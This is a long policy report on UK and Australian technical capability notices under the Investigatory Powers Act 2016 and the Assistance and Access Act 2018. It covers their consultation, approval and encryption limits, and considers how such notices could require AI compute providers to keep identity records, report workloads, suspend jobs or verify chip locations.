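# Technical Capability Notices in the UK and Australia as an Alternative to Industry-Wide Mandates for AI Compute Providers

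## What a technical capability notice is and why it matters for AI compute

A technical capability notice is a government order to one named company to build or keep the technical means of helping the authorities. In the UK a senior minister gives these notices under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and in Australia the Attorney-General gives them under the Assistance and Access Act 2018. Both laws cover companies that carry or store people's communications, such as telephone networks, messaging services and cloud storage firms. A 1994 US law instead places one standing duty on every telecommunications carrier. The choice between these approaches has recently become relevant to AI policy because researchers and legislators want companies that supply computing power for AI to have certain technical means ready as well.

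### Capability and authority

All of these laws address the same practical problem. A warrant gives investigators legal permission and obliges a company to help, but it doesn't give the company the technical means to do so. The UK government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) says a warrant can require a company to take the steps that are reasonably practicable. If engineers have designed a service so that nobody can pick out one customer's messages, few steps are practicable and the warrant produces little. Building the missing tool after the warrant arrives may take too long for the investigation. Governments therefore want companies to prepare in advance so that, when a warrant arrives, they "can give effect to it securely and quickly", in the code's words.

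This section distinguishes capability, the technical means of giving access or help, from authority, the legal permission to use that means in a given case. Ordinary talk of "government access" conflates the two.

Suppose a cloud company stores email for two million people. A minister gives it a technical capability notice requiring it to maintain a way to copy the contents of any single account in readable form and send the copy over a secure link. The company's engineers write an export tool, restrict it to a few vetted staff and set it to log every use. The notice does not authorise anyone to use the tool on an account, which requires a warrant. A year later, investigators working on a kidnapping obtain a warrant for one account, and a member of staff runs the tool on that account only.

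UK law allows an interception warrant to cover stored messages as well as messages in transit, so the warrant in this example could cover email that had been in the account for months. If the investigators had wanted to know only who held the account and when that person logged in, they would have sought a separate permission for communications data (the "who", "when", "where" and "how" of a message, without its content). The Act calls any permission that a capability may support a "relevant authorisation".

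The same division applies to encryption. Under the code, a notice may require a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption that it applied itself, so that it can do so when it receives a warrant. The notice does not require the company to remove the encryption from everyone's messages in the meantime.

That safeguard is a legal one, and the tool exists whether or not anyone has a warrant. Privacy International, a campaign group that took the government to a tribunal after press reports of a notice to Apple, argues in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that notices undermining end-to-end encryption create weak points that hackers can exploit. The strength of this objection depends on what the company has to build. A tool for exporting email that the company can already read adds some risk, chiefly from dishonest staff and stolen credentials, but a way to read messages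 that the company deliberately made unreadable, even to itself, adds far more. The same distinction applies to computing power, where some of the proposed capabilities already exist as ordinary business functions and others would be new.

### Two ways to require a capability

One legal form is an order to a named company, such as a notice under section 253 of the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The minister must consider the notice necessary for securing the capability and the required conduct proportionate to its aim. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the decision. The notice can impose only obligations listed in regulations that Parliament has approved, and it sets out the steps the company must take and a period for taking them. A company without a notice has no duty under this section to prepare, although it may still be served with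 a warrant. Two competitors with near-identical services can therefore have different duties. Officials can fit the demand to one company's systems, but they have to know which company matters before they can serve the notice.

The other form is the industry-wide duty, or blanket mandate. A legislature defines a kind of company and a capability, and every company that fits the definition must have that capability without waiting for an order. The standard example is the US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telecommunications carriers to be able to carry out authorised wiretaps. A new entrant can read the duty in the published law and design for it from the start. The drawback is that companies that will never receive a warrant must also prepare for one.

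### Where the notices came from

The British design dates from section 12 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, which set up a two-stage process. A minister first made a general order, which both Houses of Parliament had to approve, and then gave notices to individual providers. According to the Act's official notes, the order described in general terms the interception capability that providers might have to supply, while each notice gave the precise steps required. The minister could go to court to enforce a notice.

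A provider that objected could refer its notice to the Technical Advisory Board, which examined the technical requirements and the cost. The provider did not have to comply while the Board considered the matter, and the minister could then withdraw the notice or confirm it, with or without changes. The Board was not created until May 2002, according to its 2011–12 report, and the general order on interception capability was made the same year.

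The 2000 power was fairly narrow. It covered only public postal and telecommunications services, and it supported only interception warrants. It also excluded businesses whose telecommunications service was just a way of reaching something else, and the official example was telephone banking.

Section 253 of the 2016 Act kept the two-step design and widened the purposes of a notice. A UK notice can now also prepare a company for equipment interference (hacking into devices), the bulk acquisition of data and requests for communications data. The minister can serve notices on companies outside the UK. The range of companies covered is intentionally broad, and the *Notices regime code of practice* expressly includes cloud-based services. The Act also introduced approval by a Judicial Commissioner. The section's provisions on regulations came into force in February 2017, and the power to give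 notices followed in March 2018.

Australia's Parliament passed its own Act in December 2018, after a debate mostly about encrypted messaging. The Act created three instruments and gave the strongest the British name, technical capability notice. The two weaker ones are a technical assistance request, which is voluntary, and a technical assistance notice, which orders a company to help with means it already has. No request or notice may require a systemic weakness, meaning a weakness that affects a whole class of technology. British law has no exact counterpart to this limit.

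### Why AI policy has taken an interest

Legislators in both countries wrote these powers for policing and intelligence, with suspects' messages in mind, not the training of AI models. Anyone who proposes such notices for AI oversight is therefore arguing by analogy, which borrows the form of the order but leaves open whether the existing powers could cover AI oversight.

The analogy attracts people because a few companies hold the computing power behind the most capable AI models, usually called frontier AI. A compute provider is a company that rents out or operates the data-centre computing power used to train and run AI models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described a concentrated market of very large providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, in which leading AI developers either owned such infrastructure or had close ties to a firm that did.

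Few companies in 2024 could supply enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and few customers could rent that many. The number of operations in a run equals the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed achieved. For a 90-day run with chips achieving 34 per cent of their peak, Heim and colleagues estimated that around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would be needed. The same calculation using the H100's advertised peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second gives closer to 40,000.

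Heim and colleagues therefore proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks help control money laundering. Providers would secure the models and data in their care, keep records of customers and usage, verify what large customers report about themselves, and enforce the rules by restricting access. In legal form, the scheme is an industry-wide duty with a high threshold. It applies to any provider able to host frontier work, including a company that uses its data centres only for itself.

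The paper also assessed what providers could technically do. It judged record keeping highly feasible, since providers already collect most of the data for billing. Telling a very large training run apart from other work and estimating its size were both likely feasible. Checking finer details, such as which data a customer had trained on, was impossible without looking at the customer's code or data. Cutting off a customer's account was already routine.

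That last finding reverses the usual surveillance problem. In disputes over encryption, governments have the authority of a warrant, but the company lacks the capability to comply. Compute providers have long been able to stop a customer, but Heim and colleagues found that US law gave the government no explicit power to make them stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be used maliciously. The closest existing powers did not cover domestic developers at all. The paper's main legal reference point was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required reports on large computing clusters and on foreign customers' large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

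The paper also acknowledges a weakness in using providers as intermediaries. Where the provider and the AI developer are the same firm, or close financial partners, both gain from rapid progress and have reason to under-report. The paper suggests outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for the providers themselves.

### Rules and bills of 2025 and 2026

US policy has since relied mainly on export controls. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

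The replacement deals directly with rented computing power. Since 2009 BIS had held that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside export control (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), so a Chinese company could lawfully rent, in a third country, chips it could not lawfully import. BIS (2026) said its new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, was meant to close that route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who re-exports the chips, or transfers them within a country, needs one under the same conditions.

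The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, a small fraction of the cluster in the 2024 calculation. The total includes linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing one customer's share among several buildings.

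This is a licensing rule and requires nobody to build anything, but an operator can hardly tell whether it is near the threshold without knowing who ultimately owns each large customer and how much computing power that customer can use across its sites. Morrison Foerster therefore advised data-centre operators to reassess their customer due diligence. A general rule of this kind may lead to some of the record keeping that Heim and colleagues wanted, though only for one set of foreign customers.

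A second American proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check that exported AI chips have not been diverted. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee passed it in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism could range from on-site audits to automatic location checks. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so an operator who expects an inspection can move the chips first. In mid-November 2026 the bill was one of three chip-security measures in contention for the Senate's annual defence bill.

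The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, in an MIT Technology Review interview, recalled Nvidia staff telling him the company could do it. This is weak evidence that tracking is feasible, because Foster co-sponsors the bill, had nothing in writing, and got no public confirmation from Nvidia. The account is more useful for comparing general mandates with notices to individual companies. An association responding to a general mandate has to speak for every member, including the least able, whereas one company in a technical discussion can answer for its own product. A notice system makes that company-specific discussion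 part of the legal process.

### Four oversight features

An oversight feature is a function built into a compute provider's service so that a public authority can check or stop certain uses of AI. Four such features recur in these proposals, and some are better suited to a technical capability notice than others.

Customer identity records contain verified information about who rents computing power above a set scale and who ultimately owns the renter. Banks keep equivalent records under "know your customer" rules. Heim and colleagues thought identity checks would probably be feasible if providers made them rigorous and limited them to large customers. The capability to produce these records is easy to separate from the authority to see them, because the provider keeps the records and an official needs a further legal demand to get access.

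Under a workload reporting rule, a provider informs an authority when a very large computing task, typically the training of one model, has passed a threshold. The provider can estimate the task's size from its billing data, using the multiplication above, or measure it more precisely from counters on the chips. A developer could try to stay below the threshold by training a model in stages with several providers, so Heim and colleagues wanted providers to track the rate of use as well as the total. It might also disguise the pattern of its computation. Workload reporting fits the notice model less well than identity records do, because a standing duty to report discloses the information automatically, leaving nothing for a warrant to authorise. A law could restore the separation between recording and disclosure by requiring providers to hold the figures until an official obtains an order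 for them.

The ability to suspend a workload on lawful order is most similar to the email company's export tool. The provider maintains a reliable way to halt or slow a particular customer's task and uses it when someone with legal authority orders it. A provider can easily shut down a whole account, but according to the 2024 assessment, it could not stop one particular model and leave the customer's other work alone unless it could see the customer's code or data. This ability also has the export tool's drawback, because an intruder who gained control of it could halt a hospital's or a competitor's work.

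Confirming where chips are means getting evidence that the hardware is where its owner declared. Inspectors can count the chips, or the company can sign a statement. Location can also be checked automatically. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of less than ten milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A compute provider can admit inspectors and sign statements on its own, but the signed reply depends on hardware and firmware that the chip's manufacturer controls. A notice that demanded it from the compute provider alone could therefore be addressed to the wrong company.

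## Which companies can be served and what they can be told to build

A minister can give a company a notice only if the law covers that kind of company and allows that kind of demand. The UK defines the companies broadly but limits the demands to a closed list. Australia has a longer list of companies, three instruments of different strength, and a ban on certain weaknesses in encryption.

### Who counts as an operator in the UK

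Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* allows the Secretary of State, a senior minister, to give a notice to a "relevant operator". The term covers postal operators, telecommunications operators and anyone who proposes to become either. According to the *Notices regime code of practice*, a company is a telecommunications operator if it offers a telecommunications service to people in the UK, or if it controls or provides a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the UK or controlled from there. A company whose system is entirely abroad also counts if someone else uses that system to serve people in the UK.

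The definitions describe functions, so they cover far more than telephone companies. A telecommunication system is any system, including its equipment, that exists to help transmit communications by electrical or electromagnetic means. A company provides a telecommunications service if it gives people access to such a system and the facilities to use it. It also provides one if it helps them create, manage or store communications that may travel over the system, so webmail, messaging apps and cloud services are included. An online marketplace may be an operator because its users can message each other, but only in relation to that messaging function. Hotels and airport lounges that offer guests an internet connection may also qualify.

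A notice can require a company abroad to act outside the UK, but the minister has less power to enforce it than a notice to a company in the UK. Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, every recipient must comply, and the minister can seek a court order against any recipient in the UK. The minister can seek an order against a company abroad only if the notice relates to interception or to requests for communications data. A foreign phone maker that received a notice about equipment interference would therefore have a legal duty to comply, but the section gives the minister no way to enforce that duty in court.

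Because the definition includes would-be operators, a start-up can receive a notice before it has any users. An amendment to section 253 also lets the minister give a notice to one operator to secure the capability of another. For example, if one company runs a messaging app and another stores the messages, the minister could require the storage company to build the tool that the app company would need when a warrant arrived. Under the code, when several companies contribute to a service, the obligation will fall on the one that can carry it out, as long as imposing it on that company is necessary and proportionate.

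*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* exclude any company whose only telecommunications service is part of its banking, insurance, investment or other financial business. They also exempt small operators from the obligations on interception and equipment interference. An operator is small if it neither provides nor intends to provide a telecommunications service to more than 10,000 people, so a start-up with 200 users that plans to reach a million is not exempt.

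The code describes this second rule as a protection for small companies, but the rule does not cover the obligations on communications data, which have no size threshold. An operator with 500 customers could still receive a notice imposing those obligations.

In practice, notices probably go to fewer companies than the law allows. The code says that they are likely to go only to operators that have to act on warrants or data requests "on a recurrent basis". A hotel could legally receive one, but this is very unlikely. However, the code is only guidance, and the word "likely" leaves the minister room to serve notices more widely.

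### What a UK notice must be for

A UK notice can only secure help with the relevant authorisations listed in section 253. These are warrants for interception and equipment interference, the bulk versions of both, warrants for the bulk acquisition of communications data, and narrower permissions for officials to obtain communications data in particular cases.

A company can be told to build a capability before any warrant exists, but the capability has to serve one of the permissions listed in section 253. For example, the minister could not use section 253 to make a cloud company build a system that reports its market share to an economic regulator every month, because none of the listed permissions concerns market share.

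The minister has more freedom with a national security notice under section 252 than with a technical capability notice. A national security notice can require an operator to take any steps the minister considers necessary in the interests of national security, including supplying services or facilities that help an intelligence agency work more securely or effectively. These steps don't have to come from a list of permitted obligations or be linked to a relevant authorisation. The main legal limits are that the notice applies only to operators in the UK and that its main purpose can't be to make the operator do something that requires a warrant.

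### The closed list of obligations

*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* set out the obligations that Parliament has approved for notices in three schedules, one each for interception, communications data and equipment interference. The interception schedule is the most precise.

An operator with an interception notice must be able to carry out a warrant and hand over the results within one working day of receiving a copy of the warrant, unless the notice allows longer. The Regulations define one working day as 24 hours, not counting time outside working days. If a warrant arrives at 3 p.m. on a Friday, the operator has until 3 p.m. on Monday, or on Tuesday if Monday is a public holiday. Where reasonably practicable, it must send the intercepted messages to an agreed hand-over point as close to real time as it can.

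Under the Regulations, the operator must also be able to intercept the communications of one in every 10,000 of the service's UK users at the same time. A company with 40 million UK users would therefore need the capacity to intercept 4,000 people at once. If each interception lasted three months, that capacity would cover 16,000 people over a year. Users abroad don't count, so if only 10 million of the 40 million were in the UK, the figure would be 1,000. The minister can set a lower number in the notice, but not a higher one.

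The operator must also be able to capture everything the warrant covers and, where reasonably practicable, disclose nothing else. The equipment must be at least as reliable as the system that carries the messages. Auditors must be able to confirm that the intercepted messages are the ones the warrant describes. The operator must follow the security standards in the notice, so that as few people as possible learn about the interception. The Regulations also have a short list of obligations for postal operators, who may have to be able to open, copy and reseal a letter.

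The schedules on communications data and equipment interference have no one-in-10,000 ceiling, and they leave the deadlines to the notice or, for communications data, to an agreement with the minister. An operator may have to install and maintain government-supplied equipment for obtaining communications data. For equipment interference, the operator must be able to help the authorities get into a device and to send them the data they need to do so, if the notice names that type of data.

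All three schedules require the operator to tell the minister, within a reasonable time, about planned changes to the services the notice covers and about new services in development. A notice can therefore affect a company's product planning for as long as it lasts, which is two years unless the minister renews it, adds to it or revokes it earlier.

The list limits the results a notice can require, but not the means. To meet the one-day deadline, for example, a notice can require a company to "provide, modify, test, develop or maintain" any apparatus or system it needs. That could mean a small change to an existing tool for one company and a year of engineering for another. A minister who wants a result that isn't on the list must first make new regulations and get Parliament to approve them. Even then, section 253 permits a new obligation only if the minister considers it reasonable for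 making it practicable for companies to help with relevant authorisations, so new regulations could not turn the notice into a general instrument for supervising technology companies.

### Encryption under a UK notice

The Act uses the term "electronic protection", which includes encryption. A notice can require an operator to be able to disclose data in intelligible form, to remove the protection, or to let the authorities remove it.

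The main limit is that a notice can cover only protection that the operator applied itself or that somebody else applied on its behalf. If a cloud company encrypts all the files on its disks and holds the keys, the minister can require it to be able to decrypt them. The same applies if the company hires a specialist firm to do the encrypting, because the code treats that firm's work as done on the company's behalf. But if a customer encrypts a file with separate software before uploading it, the notice can't require the cloud company to remove that encryption.

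The duty to be able to remove the protection also applies only where removal is reasonably practicable. Under the code, this is decided case by case, and what is practicable for one operator may not be for another. Before giving the notice, the minister must specifically consider whether removal is technically feasible and what it would cost.

The hard case is end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that runs the service can't read the messages. A minister could argue that the company applied the protection because it wrote the app that encrypts the messages. The company could reply that its users' devices applied it, with keys the company never had. The Regulations don't mention end-to-end encryption and don't settle the point. If the minister's reading is right, the company's remaining defence under the Regulations is that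 removing the protection is not reasonably practicable. The obligation is to "provide and maintain" the capability, and "provide" is wide enough to include building a tool that does not yet exist.

A warrant can go slightly further than a notice here. Under the code, for example, a warrant may require an operator that removes encryption for its own business reasons to hand over the readable version, no matter who applied the encryption.

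### Australia's three instruments

In 2018, the Assistance and Access Act added the Australian powers to the Telecommunications Act 1997 as Part 15. The version of Part 15 dated 5 March 2025 contains three instruments, each more forceful than the one before (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

An agency that makes a technical assistance request must tell the company that it is free to refuse. Requests can come from the heads of ASIO (the domestic security service), the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (which works abroad), the Australian Signals Directorate (which handles signals intelligence and cyber security), and the "interception agencies" (police forces and crime and corruption commissions). The agency can ask for help that the company can already give, or ask it to develop a new capability. A company that agrees is protected from civil liability for what it does in response.

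A technical assistance notice is compulsory. The head of ASIO or of an interception agency can give one, although a state police force first needs the approval of the Australian Federal Police Commissioner. Under section 317L, the notice cannot require acts directed towards making the company capable of helping. If an email company already has a tool for exporting an account, the notice can require the company to use it, but if no tool exists, the agency must either ask the company to build one voluntarily or ask the Attorney-General to require it.

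The Attorney-General can give a technical capability notice when ASIO or an interception agency asks for one. The notice can require the company to build something new as well as to give help. Both kinds of notice must serve national security or the enforcement of criminal law against serious offences, including foreign ones. A serious offence is one with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

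| | Technical assistance request | Technical assistance notice | Technical capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | Head of ASIO, the Secret Intelligence Service, the Signals Directorate or an interception agency | Head of ASIO or an interception agency | Attorney-General |
| Must the company comply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it cover building new means? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duration if it states no expiry date | 90 days | 90 days | 180 days |

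Neither notice can run for more than 12 months without the company's agreement, although the authorities can issue a new one on the same terms when it expires. These powers also make requests for voluntary help less voluntary, because a company that refuses the police knows that they can then order the same help or ask the Attorney-General to order it.

More bodies can now use these instruments. Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) reviews whether security laws are necessary and proportionate. The monitor's 2020 review, *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018*, recommended extending the powers to anti-corruption bodies. Members of the governing coalition later retreated from that plan, as InnovationAus reported in *Govt backtracks on plan to extend encryption powers to corruption watchdogs*.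 By March 2025, however, the list of interception agencies included the National Anti-Corruption Commission and similar bodies in five states.

### Providers and acts on the Australian lists

Section 317C defines a "designated communications provider" through a table of 15 categories. Some cover carriers and the companies that arrange or support their services. Others cover anyone who provides an electronic service, including a website, that has "one or more end-users in Australia". Software developers are also covered, as are companies that make, supply, install or maintain network facilities, customers' equipment and data processing devices. The rest of the categories cover makers of components for network facilities and customers' equipment.

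The Australian table therefore extends further back along the supply chain than the UK definition does. The UK definition covers companies that provide a telecommunications service or system, while the Australian table can also cover companies that made a part inside the equipment or wrote software that runs on it. Even a note-taking website with one user in Melbourne is a designated communications provider, whereas the UK minister can impose interception duties only on an operator that has, or plans to have, more than 10,000 users. The UK definition is wider in one respect, because it includes companies that only propose to become operators.

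A company on the list need not change its business operations until an agency approaches it, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Scenarios*. The agency's demand must then relate to the company's "eligible activities", which the table lists beside each category. For a laptop maker, these include making devices for use in Australia. A demand unrelated to those devices would need a basis in another category.

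Section 317E contains the "listed acts or things", the nearest Australian equivalent to the UK Regulations. A company may have to supply technical information, install or test software, deliver warrant material in a particular format, or give access to its equipment and services. It may have to help develop or test a technology, warn the agencies about changes that would affect a warrant, alter a feature of its service, or substitute one service for another. It may also have to remove electronic protection that it applied, or conceal a covert operation, though not through false statements or dishonest conduct.

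Unlike the UK Regulations, the Australian list sets no deadline and no number of people a company must be able to cover at once. Each notice sets its own terms. The list is also easier to extend. The Home Affairs Minister can use a legislative instrument to add kinds of help that a company can be required to become capable of giving, after considering law enforcement, national security and the likely effect on providers. An agency making a voluntary request can ask for help that isn't on the list without the Minister adding it first.

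Australian law, like British law, separates capability from authority. Under section 317ZH, a notice has no effect to the extent that it would require a company to do something for which the agency itself would need a warrant, but it can require the company to help carry out an existing warrant. The government told the INSLM that notices therefore only make lawfully obtained data accessible and comprehensible. The INSLM did not accept that this distinction justified weaker safeguards, citing the importance of trust in digital systems and the wide, unknown effects of technology. That is a fair objection to relying on warrants alone, because a badly designed access tool can endanger people not named in any warrant.

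### The ban on systemic weaknesses

Section 317ZG sets the best-known Australian limit. Agencies can't ask or require a company to build a systemic weakness or "systemic vulnerability" into encryption or other electronic protection, and they can't stop a company from repairing one. These rules apply to all three instruments, including voluntary requests, and any part of an instrument that would breach them has no legal effect.

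A systemic weakness is one that "affects a whole class of technology", but the definition excludes a weakness selectively introduced to a "target technology" connected with a particular person. A target technology can be that person's phone, the software on it, one update to that software, or a service as far as that person uses it. The agency doesn't have to know who the person is. A systemic vulnerability is defined in the same way.

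Three further rules widen the ban:

- Building a new decryption capability for a form of electronic protection counts as building a systemic weakness.
- So does any action that would make systemic methods of encryption or authentication less effective.
- Where the weakness is aimed at one person, the ban still applies if it is likely to jeopardise the security of anybody else's information. The test is whether it creates a material risk that an unauthorised third party could get at information that would otherwise be secure.

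If an agency wanted a messaging company to build a master key that opens any user's messages, the ban on systemic weaknesses would clearly apply, since the key would be a new decryption capability and would weaken the app for everyone. The agency might instead want the company to send one suspect's phone a modified update that copies messages to the police before the app encrypts them. This update affects a target technology, so it may fall outside the definition of a systemic weakness. But if criminals could obtain it and install it on other people's phones, it might create a material risk to those people, in which case the ban would apply. The company and the agency could also disagree about whether copying a message before encryption is a decryption capability.

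The Australian government regards the limit as strong. Its Department of Home Affairs says the limit rules out special keys for law enforcement and "exceptional access" systems, and that agencies can't require a company to leave a weakness unpatched. The text of the law supports that reading for the master key and similar demands.

Critics have focused on the wording. The Part's definitions do not explain what a "class of technology" is. It could be all messaging apps, one company's app, or one version of that app. If it means all messaging apps, a flaw in a single app with five million users does not affect the whole class, but under the narrower readings it does. The additional rules on decryption and on other people's security close much of this gap, but they use terms that also need interpretation, such as "material risk".

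Public bodies made similar complaints soon after the Act passed. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *INSLM Review of the TOLA Act* (2019) described the limit as still ambiguous (TOLA is the usual abbreviation for the 2018 Act). The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), asked Parliament's intelligence committee twice in 2019 for clearer definitions of both terms and of how they interact with section 317ZG. The monitor agreed, finding that the two definitions were "overlapping, create confusion and are not fit for purpose", as InnovationAus reported in *Encryption laws need judicial oversight*. The monitor also wanted an independent tribunal to rule on such technical questions.

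The parliamentary committee (PJCIS) published its *Review of the amendments made by the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment* in December 2021. It made 29 recommendations and wanted to keep the powers with more safeguards, according to its announcement, *Review of TOLA Assistance and Access Regime*. It also recommended deleting the references to "systemic vulnerability", InnovationAus reported. In March 2025 the Act still contained both that term and "systemic weakness", with the same duplicated definitions.

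The critics have the better case on drafting. Lawyers are likely to look for a difference between two terms that share a definition, and a company can't plan around a class whose size nobody has fixed. The uncertainty is greatest for tools aimed at individual suspects, where engineering details determine whether the ban applies. The ban operates automatically, but somebody still has to decide whether it covers a given tool, and a company that refuses to comply with a notice risks being wrong.

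### Keeping a capability and building one

Section 317ZGA adds limits that apply only to the Australian technical capability notice. The notice can't require a telecommunications provider to make its service or system capable of interception or of delivering intercepted material to the authorities, or to keep the kinds of communications data covered by Australia's data-retention law. It also can't make an internet provider keep a record of the addresses its subscribers visit. A separate law, the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979, deals with interception, delivery and data retention.

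The two countries therefore use the same name for different powers. Interception capability is the most detailed part of the British list, but an Australian notice can't require a telecommunications service to have it. Australia regulates interception capability under the 1979 Act and uses notices for other kinds of technical help.

The UK and Australian powers differ most over encryption. If an email company encrypts its customers' stored messages and holds the keys, the UK minister can require it to keep the means of decrypting them, so that it can produce readable messages when a warrant arrives. In Australia, an agency with a warrant can use a notice to make the company decrypt messages with the keys it has. But under section 317T, a capability notice cannot require the company to become or remain able to remove electronic protection. The Home Affairs Minister's power to add new kinds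 of help might narrow that exception, but it could not override section 317ZG's ban on new decryption capabilities.

The company might then decide to redesign its service so that only customers hold the keys. If it has a UK notice with a decryption obligation, it must tell the minister about the plan, and the notice can require it to preserve a way of reading the messages if that is reasonably practicable. Once the redesign is complete, a UK minister could still argue that the company should build a new way to read the messages. The Australian Attorney-General could not require the company to build one, and an Australian agency could not ask it to do so voluntarily.

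## Consultation, approval and payment before a notice is given

The statutory lists limit what a notice can require, but officials and the company work out its specific duties in talks before the notice is given. Both countries make these talks compulsory. In the UK, a Judicial Commissioner must then approve the minister's decision. In Australia, two ministers make the decision, although the company can first demand an outside assessment of the proposal.

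### Talks with the company in the UK

Contact usually begins informally, long before a notice is proposed. Under the *Notices regime code of practice*, the minister's representatives approach companies likely to receive a notice, advise them on what it may require and help them prepare. The representatives include intelligence agency staff and the National Technical Assistance Centre, which gives the agencies technical support with interception.

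Suppose officials approach an email company about a tool for exporting individual accounts. The company's engineers might explain that they will move every mailbox to a new storage system in nine months, so a tool for the old system would soon be useless. Officials could not easily learn that from outside the company, and early discussion also gives the company time to plan.

If the minister then considers a notice appropriate, section 255(2) of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the minister to consult the company before giving it. The minister can leave the meetings to officials. Under the code, the two sides must discuss the capability's design, cost and feasibility, so that the company doesn't build something that fails to meet the notice. They also settle details such as how quickly the company must install security updates on interception equipment and who in the company will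 receive the notice.

Section 255 sets no minimum length for this consultation. Companies should use it to raise any doubts about whether the demands are reasonable, affordable or feasible, and foreign companies should also raise any fear that complying would break their own country's law. The minister must take into account any concerns that remain at the end, but doesn't have to accept them.

### What the minister must weigh

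Section 255(3) lists five matters that the minister has to consider, and the code explains how:

- The likely benefits of the notice. These can include future benefits, so a company that receives few warrants today may still get a notice if officials expect more.
- The likely number of users of the service, if anyone knows it. The code treats this number as a guide to how much the authorities need the capability, not to how many people a faulty tool would put at risk.
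- Whether the company can technically comply, in the light of what it has told officials.
- The likely cost, including the cost of security measures. The minister considers whether the notice is affordable and good value for money.
- Any other effect on the company, such as a delay to a new product.

Section 255(4) applies the feasibility and cost tests separately to any duty to remove encryption, so the practicality of that duty must be examined even if the notice as a whole looks affordable.

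The Act's general privacy duties also require the minister to consider whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same result, and to have regard to privacy and to the public interest in secure telecommunication systems.

None of these provisions ranks the factors or sets a threshold. If the export tool cost £4 million and served 30 warrants a year for five years, it would cost about £27,000 per warrant. A minister might well accept that figure for kidnappings but reject it for minor frauds.

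### Approval by a Judicial Commissioner

Under section 254 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Judicial Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions that the notice is necessary and that the required conduct is proportionate. The Commissioner must apply the principles that a court would apply on judicial review.

In judicial review, courts check whether official decisions are lawful. Broadly, a court asks whether the official had the legal power to act, followed a fair procedure, considered the relevant matters and reached a rational conclusion. It doesn't ask what the court itself would have decided. Judges look more closely at decisions that interfere with a right such as privacy, and section 254 similarly requires enough care to satisfy the Act's general privacy duties.

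In the example, a Commissioner could not refuse approval just because they would have preferred a £1 million tool that covered most of the cases. The Commissioner could refuse if the minister had ignored the company's evidence that the cheaper tool would work, or if nothing in the papers supported the estimate of 30 warrants a year.

Section 254 doesn't require the Commissioner to decide separately whether the company can build the tool or what it should cost, so those questions are considered only as part of proportionality. It also gives the company no right to address the Commissioner, who might see its objections only as officials have presented them.

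The Judicial Commissioners can get technical help. *Technology Advisory Panel*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), describes a panel that gives independent advice on technology to the Commissioner, who heads the Judicial Commissioners, and to the Commissioner's team. Much of the advice is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders generally can't tell whether the panel examined a particular notice.

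A Commissioner who refuses approval must give the minister written reasons. The minister can then drop the notice or, unless the refusal came from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide. If the Investigatory Powers Commissioner refuses, the minister can't give the notice and has no further appeal, but section 254 doesn't prevent the minister from consulting the company again and proposing something narrower. The company has no matching right to contest an approval at this stage, although it can ask for a review once it has received the notice.

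A Commissioner is likely to reject a notice that the minister has justified badly, though less likely to reject one based on a plausible but mistaken account of how the company's systems work.

### The Australian consultation period

Part 15 of Australia's Telecommunications Act 1997 (Australian Parliament, 2025) sets out more definite steps. The Attorney-General must first send the company a written consultation notice that describes the proposal and invites a submission. The company normally has at least 28 days to reply, and the Attorney-General must consider any submission that arrives in time.

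The 28-day minimum does not apply if the Attorney-General is satisfied that the matter is urgent, if allowing 28 days is impracticable, or if the company waives the period. The Attorney-General must still send the proposal, set a time limit and consider the reply. However, the law sets no lower limit for an urgent case, so the company might have only a few days to respond.

The Attorney-General doesn't have to send a written consultation notice if a new notice imposes substantially the same requirements as an old one and starts as soon as the old one expires. The Attorney-General must still consult the company, unless the company waives that too, but the law doesn't specify what form the consultation must take.

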